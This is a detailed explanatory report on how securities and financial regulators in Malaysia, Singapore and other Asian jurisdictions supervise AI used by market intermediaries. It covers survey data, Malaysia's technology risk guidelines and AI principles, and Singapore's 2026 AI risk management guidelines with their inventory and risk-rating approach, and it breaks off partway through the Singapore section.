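# How Regulators in Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and India Supervise AI Use by Market Intermediaries

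## Market intermediaries, their regulators and the tools of supervision

Market intermediaries are firms licensed to connect investors with financial markets. Stockbrokers carry out clients' orders on an exchange. Fund managers pool investors' money and decide what to buy with it. Investment advisers recommend purchases but leave the decision to the client, and research providers sell opinions on securities. Governments license these firms and appoint regulators to supervise them because clients usually know less than the firms do, and the firms' orders can move prices.

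Many intermediaries now use AI to answer clients, write research, choose investments, look for fraud and place trades. Regulators in Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and India have responded in different ways. Some publish principles and let firms decide how to apply them, while others require firms to register AI systems, report on them or accept liability for their output.

### Where intermediaries use AI

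The most useful adoption figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), published by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of securities regulators. It reports two 2024 surveys of very different groups, with similar questions in each.

One industry survey drew 184 responses. About half of respondents (49%) had adopted AI, mostly for office work, with 41% using it in production and 8% running a pilot. The uses named most often were internal productivity support (30%), market analysis (28%), internal chatbots (26%) and code generation (25%). Only 7.6% named algorithmic trading or market making, and 6.5% named robo-advising (automated investment advice). The respondents included exchanges as well as brokers and fund managers, so 49% is not strictly the adoption rate for intermediaries.

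The other survey went to 24 national regulators and six self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that police their own members. IOSCO asked them which uses of AI they had seen, or expected soon, in their markets. Client communication was the most common answer (67%), followed by algorithmic trading (63%), robo-advising and asset management (60%) and surveillance and fraud detection (53%). These percentages are shares of regulators, not of brokers, and a regulator could report a use it had seen at only one broker.

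The two rankings also differ on internal productivity support, which came first on the industry's list and tied for fifth on the regulators'. A likely reason is that regulators hear about uses that affect clients or order books, while a tool that summarises documents for staff is hard to see from outside the firm. Even firms that use AI rarely use it to handle orders. IOSCO cites research by the consultancy Coalition Greenwich in which 85% of asset managers used AI, but only 25% of the traders surveyed at investment firms were considering it for equity trading.

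All of this fieldwork is now two years old. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, concluded in June 2026 that adoption appeared to have sped up since 2024, though unevenly across firms and countries. The 49% figure is therefore probably a minimum now. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) places large trading firms and asset managers among the more advanced users, with current uses that include high-frequency trading, customer service, research and volatility forecasting.

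### Predictive models, language models and agents

A rule written for one type of AI can fit another badly, so the differences matter to a supervisor.

A predictive model learns from past data to forecast a number or assign a category. Before sending a large order to market, a broker can use such a model to estimate how far the order will push the price and choose the route and timing that cost the client least. These models usually return the same output for the same input, so a tester can rerun a disputed decision to see what happened.

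A language model is trained on text and produces text or code in response to instructions. A broker might use one in its app's chat window to draft replies to clients' questions, such as what a company reported last quarter. Many firms first retrieve the relevant documents and include them in the model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces invented facts but does not eliminate them. The model can also give different answers to the same question, so one good test result proves much less than it would for a model that forecasts prices.

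An AI agent plans and takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. IOSCO uses a definition from the Bank for International Settlements, which covers systems built on language models with added planning, long-term memory and access to outside tools, including the ability to trade. For example, a client might tell a broker's agent to raise cash for a tuition bill by March while keeping 60% of the account in shares. The agent would then check the holdings, pick what to sell, place the orders and confirm that they went through. In 2024 regulators told IOSCO that firms were experimenting with virtual assistants for order execution. By October 2026 the FSB wanted firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must stop and ask a person, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026).

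A system can act without approval and still not be an agent. The American exchange Nasdaq runs an order type in which a machine-learning model resets a holding period as often as every 30 seconds, using more than 140 data points, without anyone approving each change. But the model chooses only one number, normally between 0.25 and 2.50 milliseconds. It makes no plans and uses no other tools, so a supervisor can list in advance everything it can do. That is much harder with the tuition-bill agent. IOSCO warns that the boundaries between types of AI are blurry, and many products combine them.

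### Who supervises whom

Three of the five authorities are securities regulators only: the Securities Commission Malaysia (SC), Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Each licenses or registers intermediaries and polices the capital market. The central banks of Malaysia and India (Bank Negara Malaysia and the Reserve Bank of India) and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority supervise the banks.

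The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) have a wider remit. MAS is Singapore's central bank and also supervises its banks, insurers and securities firms, so it can issue one document on AI that covers all of them. The FSA also oversees banking, insurance and securities. The Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission, which is attached to the FSA, inspects securities firms and recommends penalties, which the FSA then decides on.

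In Hong Kong and Malaysia, a bank that is also a market intermediary can have two regulators. A Hong Kong bank that sells funds or deals in shares must register with the SFC for that business, but the Hong Kong Monetary Authority supervises it day to day. Malaysian investment banks answer to both the SC and the central bank. If such a bank buys one AI tool for its whole wealth business, it may have to meet two sets of expectations, whereas a bank in Singapore deals only with MAS.

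The five regulators talk to each other, and staff from all of them sit on IOSCO's AI working group. According to the press release in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), MAS official Lim Tuang Lee chaired the IOSCO task force above that group from March 2022 to April 2026.

### Statutes, binding rules and guidance

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, such as Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance or India's SEBI Act. Statutes create the regulator, make it an offence to do certain business without a licence, and set the maximum penalties. They rarely mention AI, and legislatures are slow to amend them.

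A regulator or ministry makes binding rules under powers granted by statute. MAS calls many of its binding rules Notices, while SEBI issues regulations and binding circulars. To establish a breach, the regulator has to show what the rule required and that the firm did not do it. It does not also have to argue that the firm's conduct was unreasonable.

Regulators enforce guidance indirectly. Under Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance, a broker that ignores one of the SFC's published codes is not liable to proceedings for that failure alone, but a court must take the code into account where it is relevant. The SFC also uses its codes to judge whether a firm remains "fit and proper", as every licence holder must. If it decides that the broker is not, it can suspend or revoke the licence, or impose a fine of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made, whichever is greater. The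 broker can therefore depart from the code if it can later persuade the SFC that what it did instead was good enough. MAS treats breaches of its Guidelines more mildly. A breach is not an offence, but how well a firm follows the Guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of how risky the firm is, and so how closely MAS watches it.

Regulatory documents with the same name can differ in legal force. Malaysia's Capital Markets and Services Act lets the SC take administrative action against firms that do not comply with its guidelines, so an SC guideline is much closer in force to a Singapore Notice than to a Singapore Guideline. Japan's FSA formally addresses its supervisory guidelines to its own staff, as instructions on how to supervise, but firms read them to learn what examiners will ask.

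International texts rank below all of these. The FSB's sound practices and IOSCO's work on AI do not bind any firm, and they matter to a broker only once its own regulator adopts their ideas.

### What each tool tells the regulator

Principles-based guidance states the outcome or conduct that the regulator expects and leaves the method to the firm. Registration puts a firm, or one of its systems, on an official list before it operates, and the listing body can refuse. A notification duty is lighter because the firm must tell the regulator about a system, a change or an incident but need not wait for approval. Incident reporting is a form of notification that covers something that has already gone wrong. Regulators use periodic reports to ask many firms the same questions at fixed intervals.

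In an inspection, the regulator's staff examine one firm's records, systems and people, on site or remotely. A thematic review covers one subject across several firms and usually leads to published findings. Sanctions range from a reprimand or fine to the loss of a licence.

| Tool | What the regulator learns | When it learns it | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles-based guidance | Almost nothing until someone checks | At the next inspection or review | The firm, which turns outcomes into procedures |
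| Registration | Who is operating and, if the duty covers systems, what each system is for | Before operation starts | The firm applies; the regulator or an exchange vets |
| Notification | That a particular system or change exists | Around the time of the event | The firm |
| Periodic report | How many systems firms run, and for what purposes | At fixed intervals | The firm compiles; the regulator analyses |
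| Incident report | What failed, and whom it hurt | Soon after the firm notices | The firm |
| Thematic review | How practice varies across a sample of firms | When the regulator picks the subject | Shared between the regulator and the sampled firms |
| Inspection | How one firm's controls work in practice | On the regulator's timetable, or after a complaint | The regulator's staff |
| Sanction | Little that is new, though other firms learn where the limits lie | After the breach, sometimes years after | The regulator, which must make its case |

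Publishing a principle takes few resources, but a regulator can find out whether firms follow it only by inspecting them. Inspectors normally start with the firm's AI inventory, an internal list of the AI systems it uses with their purposes, owners and risk ratings. Incident reports depend on the firm noticing a problem. A firm will notice within minutes if its trading system sends a thousand wrong orders, but it may never notice, and so never report, that a chatbot has given slightly unsuitable advice to some clients for six months.

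Regulators monitor AI use less closely than the table suggests. For the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), 28 authorities, nearly all of them national bodies from 19 jurisdictions, described how they track AI. Just over a third of those with supervisory powers had any AI-related reporting in place. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Most relied on surveys, which were often voluntary, and some authorities worried that the firms that answer differ from those that do not. Firms also classify models inconsistently. When they buy a model and then modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as one developed in-house. A regulator that used these answers to calculate how much its market depends on a few outside suppliers would get the wrong total.

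IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), a set of non-binding aids for inspectors to use at firms, lists reporting, examinations and direct engagement with firms among the most common sources of data for IOSCO's members, and notes that they use surveys infrequently. The FSB found that surveys were widespread, but both findings could be true if many authorities have run one survey and few have repeated it. The FSB's respondents also included bank supervisors, whose habits may differ.

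Nearly every tool in the table shows the regulator the past or a single moment. Real-time monitoring would change that, but only a few of the authorities that responded to IOSCO had it, for example in systems that use AI to analyse trading behaviour as it happens. Most did not use AI in their monitoring.

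## Malaysia: AI principles inside the technology risk guidelines

Malaysia's AI principles for brokers and fund managers are an appendix to Securities Commission Malaysia's *Guidelines on Technology Risk Management* (2023), which mostly cover servers, backups, suppliers and hacking. The principles fill two of the 44 numbered pages. Most of the rules that bind a Malaysian broker using AI are elsewhere in the guidelines and apply to any software.

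The SC published draft technology risk guidelines in August 2022, issued the guidelines a year later and gave firms another year to prepare. According to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC’s Guidelines on Technology Risk Management Take Effect Today* (2024), a revised version took effect on 19 August 2024 and replaced older guidelines on cyber risk. It covers all holders of a Capital Markets Services Licence, including brokers, fund managers and investment advisers, as well as exchanges, clearing houses and several kinds of registered person.

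The law firm Skrine lists the main changes from the 2023 text in *Securities Commission Malaysia’s revised Guidelines on Technology Risk Management comes into effect*. Firms now have to report near misses as well as incidents, assess a system's cyber security before deploying it, and run penetration tests (simulated break-ins) on new critical systems. The SC can also appoint an independent party to review a firm's compliance. The four AI principles kept their headings and their place in Appendix 3, but the SC listed guidance on the ethical use of AI among its amendments, so the text under those headings may have grown since 2023.

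### The four principles

The 2023 text does not define AI, but a footnote gives examples of its use: supporting advisory services, managing risk, identifying and monitoring clients, selecting trading algorithms and managing portfolios. The SC's draft mentioned AI principles almost four months before the release of ChatGPT, and the examples fit predictive models better than language models.

Under the first principle, accountability, a firm should set clear goals for an AI system, define roles and lines of authority within the firm or at its supplier, and manage the risks that outside suppliers bring. It should also have a contingency plan to "promptly suspend AI applications whenever required". The suspension requirement is the most concrete item in the appendix, because an inspector can ask who has the authority to switch the system off, how long that takes and what happens to clients in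 the meantime. Suspending a chatbot is fairly easy because staff can take over the chat, but a broker that suspends its order-routing model needs another way to send orders and has to decide what to do with large orders that are partly executed.

The firm should also have a workforce capable of managing AI systems "and a broad set of stakeholders". Securities Commission Malaysia's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains that these stakeholders are people whom the AI's decisions may affect, including clients.

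Under the transparency and explainability principle, a firm should be able to explain what went into a specific decision. The SC divides this into the process (how the firm governs the AI) and the outcome (the reasoning behind the algorithm's decision). The firm should also keep records so that someone can trace and audit the decision later. Any firm can explain its process, but explaining an outcome depends on the type of model. If a model scores clients for suspicious trading, a tester can rerun it with different inputs to see what raised a score. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own answer, but that explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model produced the answer. A broker can log the client's question, the documents retrieved, the model version and the reply, but the 2023 text does not make clear whether the SC would accept that log as an account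 of the reasoning.

The fairness and non-discrimination principle is the most broadly worded. Firms should design AI to respect the rule of law and "human rights, democratic values and diversity", wording nearly identical to that of the OECD's 2019 AI principles. More concretely, firms should have safeguards so that no group of users is systematically disadvantaged, and should regularly review and validate their data and models for bias. For an investment adviser, the obvious problem to look for is a tool that keeps steering small accounts towards funds with higher fees. The SC did not specify a test or a threshold, so each firm has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable.

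Under the fourth principle, practical accuracy and reliability, firms should rigorously validate and test their AI systems, protect privacy and data throughout the data's life, and secure the systems against attack. In *Opening Remarks at Catalyst Series*, Azmi (2024), speaking as the SC's chairman, said the reason is that investors expect AI-driven products to be reliable. He also invited firms to apply to an SC fund of RM30 million that pays up to 70% of the approved costs of innovative projects, normally up to RM500,000. The fund had already supported AI projects in investment advice, so the SC has helped pay for some of the kinds of tools its inspectors may have to examine.

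### How binding the principles are

The guidelines use "must" for binding duties. Appendix 3 uses "should" throughout, and the SC expects each firm to use its own judgement in adopting the principles, given its size, scale and complexity. A broker that never checks its advice model for bias has therefore not broken a clear rule. But the SC considers any departure from the guidelines' guidance when it decides whether a firm has breached them.

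The principles also gain some force from the definition of the technology risk management framework, which every firm must have and its board must approve. The 2023 text defines that framework to include principles on adopting AI, "wherever applicable". On a plain reading, a broker that uses AI must include some AI principles in its framework, although it chooses the details. Senior management must approve any departure from the framework, and can do so only with a justification and either an alternative or a reasonable timetable for complying. A firm that writes a strict AI policy into its framework is therefore bound more tightly than it would be by Appendix 3 alone.

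Some of the principles overlap with binding rules for all software, and others have no counterpart.

| Principle | What a firm should do | Nearest "must" in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Set goals and roles; be able to suspend AI promptly | Board approves the technology risk framework; firm prepares a fall-back plan before changing a system |
| Transparency and explainability | Explain how a decision came about; keep records | Firm keeps adequate system logs; no duty to explain an outcome |
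| Fairness and non-discrimination | Prevent systematic disadvantage; review data and models for bias | No specific duty |
| Practical accuracy and reliability | Validate and test; protect data and systems | Firm tests every system before deployment and protects its data |

The testing rule is hard to apply to a language model. If testing turns up a problem that could harm the firm's operations or its service to clients, the firm must report it to senior management and fix it before deployment. Programmers can fix an ordinary bug, but if a chatbot invents a figure in one answer out of 500, the firm can reduce the rate but probably can't bring it to zero. Read literally, the rule would prevent the firm from deploying the chatbot. The firm would likely rely instead on a different paragraph, under which it documents the risk that remains after treatment and manages it within its own criteria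 for acceptable risk. That paragraph is about threats and vulnerabilities in general, so the SC would have to agree that it covers invented figures.

### Notices before a launch and reports after a failure

Chapter 10 of the guidelines does not mention AI, but its notification requirement can bring a new AI system to the SC's attention. A firm must notify the SC before it launches a major technology-related service, or a major enhancement of a critical system, that may affect its business operations or clients. According to the SC's FAQ, the firm should do this after testing and before the system goes live. Firms notify the SC through Vault, its online case management system, or by email if Vault is inaccessible.

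On the notification form, the firm gives contact details for a responsible person and an alternate, marks the notice as "new", "enhancement" or "other", and provides a title, a description, the planned date and time, and an attachment. The form has no field for the type of model, its supplier or the test results, so the SC learns only as much about the AI as the firm puts in the description. The 2023 text sets no minimum notice period, so a notice sent the evening before a launch would appear to comply.

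Whether an AI tool triggers the notice depends mostly on the words "critical" and "major". The SC defines critical technology as technology that supports the firm's main business and whose failure could significantly impair its services, operations, reputation or legal compliance. It does not define "major". A tool that summarises documents for staff would probably need no notice. A broker that replaces the model that routes client orders is changing a critical system and would find it hard to call the change minor. A chatbot for all clients is probably a major new service, but a broker could argue that a trial with 50 clients is not.

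The most awkward changes are those made by a supplier. For example, a supplier might replace the language model underneath a broker's chatbot with a newer one. The app looks the same, but the answers change, perhaps for the worse. Under the binding rules on changes to IT systems, the broker must analyse the risks of every proposed change, and senior management must accept the results before deployment. If the supplier doesn't tell the broker about the new model, the broker can't follow these rules or enter the change in Vault.

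Incident reports are due much faster. On detecting a technology incident that may affect its operations or clients, or any cyber incident at all, a firm must notify the SC immediately and submit a report on the day the incident occurs. For a technology incident, the form covers:

- when it happened, what happened and how long the system was down;
- the hardware, software and operating systems affected;
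- the potential and actual numbers of clients affected, and how many made enquiries;
- what the firm did about it, and whether the problem is resolved.

The form for cyber incidents also has fields for the method of attack and for the attacker's location and IP address.

These forms suit a crashed trading platform much better than an AI model that gives bad answers. The SC defines a technology incident as an unexpected event or issue that disrupts the normal functioning of a system. If a chatbot stays online but gives slightly unsuitable advice for months, a firm could argue in good faith that nothing was disrupted. The SC could reply that unsuitable advice is not normal functioning, and the definition does list software failures and human errors among the causes. The same-day deadline is also hard to apply, because a firm may discover this kind of fault only weeks after it began. The 2024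 requirement to report near misses widens the duty but does not remove this difficulty.

### Access to suppliers' records

Few brokers build their own language models, so suppliers may hold much of the evidence about an AI tool. The SC addresses this through the broker's contracts. A firm must have a service level agreement with each third-party provider it outsources technology to, and providers include subcontractors and companies in the firm's own group. If a broker outsources its chatbot to a software company that subcontracts part of the work to a model developer, the developer can also count as a provider.

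The agreement must give the SC and the broker access to the provider's information or documents on the outsourced function when either needs them for a review or audit. It must also let the SC appoint an independent party to examine the broker's information held by the provider. The provider must notify the broker immediately of any incident, and the two sides must be able to change or end the arrangement if the SC directs the broker to do so. There must also be an exit strategy that causes little disruption. The broker remains responsible for complying with the guidelines whatever it outsources.

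All of this depends on whether the broker can get the supplier to agree to the terms. The guidelines bind the broker, and a model developer abroad has no duty to the SC unless it signs. A large bank may be able to negotiate an access clause, while a small broker that buys a standard cloud product probably has to accept the supplier's terms, look elsewhere, or apply to the SC for an exemption or variation. Even with a signed clause, the parties may dispute which documents are "related to" the outsourced function. Test results for the broker's chatbot clearly are, but a developer may refuse to include its training data.

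The compulsory contract terms require the provider to report incidents, but the 2023 text does not expressly require it to warn the broker before it changes a model. A careful broker would add that requirement to the contract.

### Audits, inspections and incident data

Each firm must have a technology audit plan that covers its critical technology, and must arrange regular audits at a frequency that suits its business and its dependence on technology. The auditors must be competent, and their report to the firm's board must include an independent opinion on the firm's risk management, governance and internal controls. The 2023 text does not require the firm to send the report to the SC, although an inspector would presumably ask for it.

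The SC also planned to have firms declare their compliance, and its chairman at the time, Awang Adek Hussin, told chief executives in *Welcoming Remarks at The CEO Engagement* (2024) that he expected a declaration from each firm by the first quarter of 2025. The SC can learn little from a declaration about how well controls work, but a firm that has made one will find it harder to plead ignorance later. Hussin also said that many firms fell short even on basic controls for critical systems, that many were not keeping up with penetration testing or regular reviews of user accounts, and that they could better manage the risks from outside suppliers. A firm that does not review who has access to its systems is probably not tracking which version of a language model is answering its clients.

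The SC's staff use the guidelines as their reference for inspections. Securities Commission Malaysia's *Enhancing Technology and Cyber Resilience* describes a series of assessments of selected firms in 2023, including on-site examinations. The problems the SC considered included unclear security roles, unassessed risks from suppliers, missing risk frameworks, and slow or incomplete responses to incidents. None of these is specific to AI, but all could affect an AI system.

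The 2023 text requires a firm to keep an inventory of all its IT systems, ranked by how critical they are, and a register of key technology risks approved by its board. It does not require an AI inventory that an inspector could use to find the firm's AI systems. Those systems should be in the IT inventory, but the firm does not have to label them as AI.

Of the incidents that firms reported through Vault in 2024, 77% were technology incidents, mainly hardware or software failures, and 23% were cyber incidents, most commonly data breaches, according to *Supervision*, Securities Commission Malaysia's review of that year. Reports had increased notably since the SC introduced the guidelines, though there were fewer cyber incidents than in 2023. Better reporting probably explains part of the increase, which the SC welcomed as giving it a clearer view of the industry. The percentages don't show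 how often AI fails, because AI failures would be counted with other software faults.

Securities Commission Malaysia's *Capital Market Stability Review 2024* (2025) covers cyber and technology risk in a thematic chapter and AI briefly in its risk outlook. The SC thought AI could reduce some risks but create others, and singled out market manipulation for closer scrutiny. It was also concerned that many firms use the same few suppliers, so one fault could affect them all at once. Its example was the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Similarly, a fault in one AI model could disrupt several brokers' chatbots if they all ran on it. Each broker must consider concentration risk when it assesses a supplier, but only the SC can add up the exposures across the market, and the notification form has no field for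 the supplier's name.

A later edition of Securities Commission Malaysia's *Supervision* page describes 2025 as the first full supervisory cycle under the revised guidelines. The SC carried out targeted thematic assessments and met boards and senior managers. It looked at governance, reporting, suppliers and technology audits. Much of its other technology work that year concerned a new cyber security law and preparations for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. The page's account of technology supervision in 2025 does not mention AI. Inspectors may well have looked at AI systems during this work, but there is no published sign that the SC has tested firms against the four principles.

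### What the industry asked for

ASIFMA, a trade association of banks, asset managers and other financial firms in Asia, answered the 2022 draft with a 25-page letter, *Response to SC Consultation on “Proposed Regulatory Framework on Technology Risk Management”* (2022). ASIFMA first asked for rules based on principles and risk, and then asked whether the framework would be mandatory. The draft used "should" even for core duties such as having an internal compliance process. If the framework was mandatory, ASIFMA argued, the SC should keep it short and general and move the detail into a separate, non-binding document. Failing that, the SC could copy Bank Negara Malaysia, which marks each paragraph of its technology risk policy with an "S" for a requirement or a "G" for a recommendation.

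The SC resolved the legal question by changing "should" to "must" in many places, including the duty to have a compliance process. This gave ASIFMA the clarity it wanted, but much of the detail stayed and became binding.

On several other points the final text moved towards ASIFMA's position. The SC had asked whether different people should be responsible for managing technology risk and carrying out the security strategy. ASIFMA objected, and the SC decided that one suitable person could do both. The draft had senior managers report deviations from the framework to the board, while the final text has them report only material ones, as ASIFMA had suggested. The SC said in *SC Issues Guidelines to Strengthen Technology Risk Management of Capital Market Entities* (2023) that it had taken the feedback into account, though other firms may have asked for the same changes.

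The compromise on group policies matters more for AI. ASIFMA wanted international firms to be able to use their global frameworks in Malaysia, with oversight by group-level managers. The SC agreed that a local firm could rely on its group's framework if it was comprehensive enough, but it treats this as outsourcing, so the local board stays responsible. If a bank's head office builds an AI tool and runs it for the Malaysian broker, head office is a third-party provider, and its agreement with the broker must give the SC access to the relevant documents.

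The SC rejected other ASIFMA proposals. ASIFMA wanted firms to choose how often to train staff in cyber security and how often to review their policies, with no more than three years between reviews, but the SC kept both as annual duties. ASIFMA also wanted to remove simulated attacks on systems hosted by suppliers, since a supplier might mistake the exercise for a real attack. The SC kept these as something firms "should" do where feasible.

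### The central bank's paper and the proposed AI law

Investment banks also have to follow developments at Bank Negara Malaysia, which published a discussion paper on AI in the financial sector in August 2025. The accountancy body ACCA was among those that responded, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Financial Sector* (2025). A discussion paper collects views and creates no duties, but it can lead to binding rules.

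If the central bank sets its own AI rules, the SC's guidelines already require a firm supervised by both regulators to comply with both sets, with the stricter requirement applying where they differ. For example, if the central bank required firms to explain AI decisions to clients, an investment bank would have to do so in its share-dealing business too. An independent broker offering the same service would still be subject only to the SC's guidance that it "should" explain them.

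Malaysia's government also proposed an AI Governance Bill in 2026. Complying with the SC's guidelines does not relieve a firm of its duties under any other written law. If the bill passes, a broker would have to meet its requirements as well as the SC's, unless Parliament exempts firms that already have a sector regulator.

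## Singapore: guidelines on AI risk for every financial institution

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines deal only with AI, unlike Malaysia's AI principles, which are an appendix to rules on technology risk. They cover every financial institution that MAS supervises, including banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers. Each firm should find out where it uses AI, list those uses, rate their risk and apply controls to match. MAS does not expect firms to do any of this until October 2027.

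MAS drew much of this method from a review of banks, which usually have risk departments and specialists who test models. A small fund manager may have neither. The securities industry complained mainly that the draft would require firms to do too much for low-risk uses of AI.

### Fourteen principles and a review of banks

MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. They cover decisions that firms make about people using AI or data analysis. These decisions should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the firm can justify it. A firm should hold AI decisions to at least the ethical standards it applies to human ones, and be accountable for the models it buys as well as those it builds. Clients should be able to query a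 decision, appeal against it and, on request, learn which data affected it and how.

The principles cover the treatment of clients in much more detail than the management of models. A broker could agree with all 14 without knowing how many AI models it used. MAS convened an industry consortium, Veritas, which from 2019 developed ways to test models against the principles, starting with credit scoring and marketing.

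In mid-2024 MAS examined how a group of banks managed the risks of their AI models, including generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). It looked at who oversaw AI, how the banks identified and listed the AI they used and rated its risk, and how they built, tested, launched, monitored and changed their models. MAS published its findings that December without naming the banks.

Banks had set up forums where several departments oversaw AI, and most had built AI inventories or were building them. They rated each use by its possible impact, the complexity of the AI and how far the bank relied on it. Independent reviewers generally checked higher-rated AI before launch, while a colleague of the developer might check a lower-rated model. The banks were using generative AI mostly to help staff, and few clients dealt with it directly.

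Some banks had also added clauses to their supplier contracts covering performance guarantees, data protection, audit rights, and a duty to tell the bank when the supplier added AI to a product. The last of these would help a Malaysian broker whose supplier can add a language model to its software without warning.

MAS presented these as good practices and encouraged other financial institutions to refer to them. The review covered a small sample of firms with more money and specialists than most brokers. It is good evidence that a large bank can run an inventory and a rating system, but it provides little information about the cost for a firm of ten people.

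### From the draft to the final text

MAS consulted on draft guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The draft turned many of the banks' practices into expectations for the whole financial sector. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) notes that MAS based the draft on the bank review and on discussions with firms. The 2018 principles remain, because MAS meant the guidelines to complement them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

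The final text keeps the draft's main parts but gives them different start dates.

| Part | Section of the final text | Applies from | What a firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 3 | 7 October 2027 | The board and senior managers decide how much AI risk to accept and who answers for it |
| Risk management systems | 4 | 7 October 2027 | The firm finds its AI, lists it and rates it |
| Life cycle controls | 5 | 7 October 2028 | The firm tests, monitors and changes AI with care that matches the rating |
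| Capabilities | 6 | 7 October 2028 | The firm makes sure it has the skills and resources for the AI it uses |

The two dates are the clearest change from the draft, in which MAS proposed a single 12-month transition period. MAS acknowledged at the time that some firms managed AI risk much better than others. The new timetable gives the less prepared firms an extra year for the most laborious part. It also follows the order of the work, since a firm must find and rate its AI before it can match its controls to a rating.

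The scope remains very wide. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the guidelines apply on a group basis and to all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. A broker therefore has to include its order-routing model as well as its chatbot, and a financial group presumably has to include its subsidiaries' AI.

MAS said that respondents had expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). ASIFMA (2026), the trade association that had also responded to Malaysia's draft, backed the overall approach but objected to much of the detail over 13 pages. It also thought the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning, although the draft mentioned agents. MAS plans to consult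 in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

### What the board and senior managers do

The board and senior managers should oversee AI risk effectively, with clear accountability. This includes setting the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to accept), risk management framework and policies. A broker's board might decide that an adviser must check any personal recommendation from a chatbot before a client receives it. Managers can build that rule into the software and inspectors can test whether it works, which they could not do with a general statement such as "low appetite for AI risk".

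ASIFMA found the board's duties in the draft too detailed. It wanted boards to set the tone, strategy and risk appetite, and to delegate everything else. Most large firms already divide the work this way, and directors who approve individual models may not understand them. But a board that delegates too much may not find out that the firm has exceeded its limits, so it needs regular reports on at least the systems with the highest risk ratings.

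More contentiously, MAS proposed that any firm with material overall AI risk should set up a dedicated committee with members from several departments. ASIFMA said this was unnecessary because most firms already had risk or cybersecurity committees that could do the job. It also asked MAS to accept global and regional committees, and to let a regional manager based outside Singapore act as the senior risk officer for AI.

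ASIFMA's case is strong on the first request, because the 2024 review had found value in several departments looking at AI together, and an existing committee can do that if it has the right members. The case for a regional committee is harder to judge. A head office in London or New York probably knows more about an AI tool it built than anyone in Singapore does, but it may pay little attention to a problem that affects only Singapore clients. ASIFMA accepted that firms relying on a global framework would have to show they had adapted it locally. MAS's summary of the final expectations, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), refers to clear accountabilities but does not mention a committee.

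### Finding the AI and keeping an inventory

Under the draft, each firm should have clear definitions, criteria and processes for identifying AI in all relevant parts of its business. It should make a control function, such as its compliance or risk department, responsible for this work.

Staff often don't know what AI their firm uses, so asking every department and having managers sign the answers can miss some of it. For example, a fund manager's data supplier might add a language model to its news service in a routine update, without anyone at the fund manager buying or approving any AI. Software that scans the firm's systems can find some of these cases, but not AI that runs entirely on a supplier's computers. ASIFMA asked MAS whether it expected automated discovery, signed statements or a mixture. A mixture seems the only workable answer for a large firm, with supplier contracts covering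 what neither method can detect.

ASIFMA wanted MAS to adopt the OECD's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It also asked MAS to stop using "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably. The definition and the choice of term determine what goes on each line of the inventory.

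Suppose a broker licenses one language model and uses it to summarise staff meetings, draft replies to clients and help programmers write code. For rating risk, an inventory with a line for each use is better than one with a line for each model, because the broker can record a purpose, owner and rating for each use instead of giving one rating to three very different uses. The broker also needs to record that all three uses rely on the same model, so that staff can see at once which uses to test again when the supplier replaces it.

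A useful entry for the client-reply tool would therefore give:

- its purpose, and any uses the broker has ruled out;
- the manager who answers for it;
- the model, its version and its supplier;
- the data it can reach, including client records;
- its risk rating and the reasons for it;
- the date and result of the last test, and any later changes.

ASIFMA asked whether several AI agents running on one system would each need an inventory entry, and warned that the inventory could become unmanageable. An agent that only reads research should not share an entry with one that can place orders, even if the same model runs both, but fifty copies of the research agent could share one.

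ASIFMA also wanted full entries only for higher-risk uses and a short form for the rest. This seems sensible if the short form is detailed enough to show when a use is no longer low-risk. ASIFMA asked for a clear test of which AI counts as relevant to Singapore, since a global trading platform might serve Singapore clients, have a few Singapore staff among its users, or have almost no connection with the country.

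### How a rating sets the controls

In the draft, MAS asked firms to assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, the same three dimensions it had seen banks use. Impact is the harm that a failure could do to clients, the firm or others. Complexity is how hard the AI is to understand and test. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the AI's output, and especially whether a person checks that output before it takes effect.

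MAS did not prescribe a scoring formula. A broker could score each dimension from 1 to 3 and add the scores, rating a total of 3 or 4 as low, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as high. The scores below are illustrative.

| Use of the same language model | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises staff meetings | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Medium |
| Drafts replies to clients, which an adviser checks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Medium |
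| Sends replies to clients directly | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | High |

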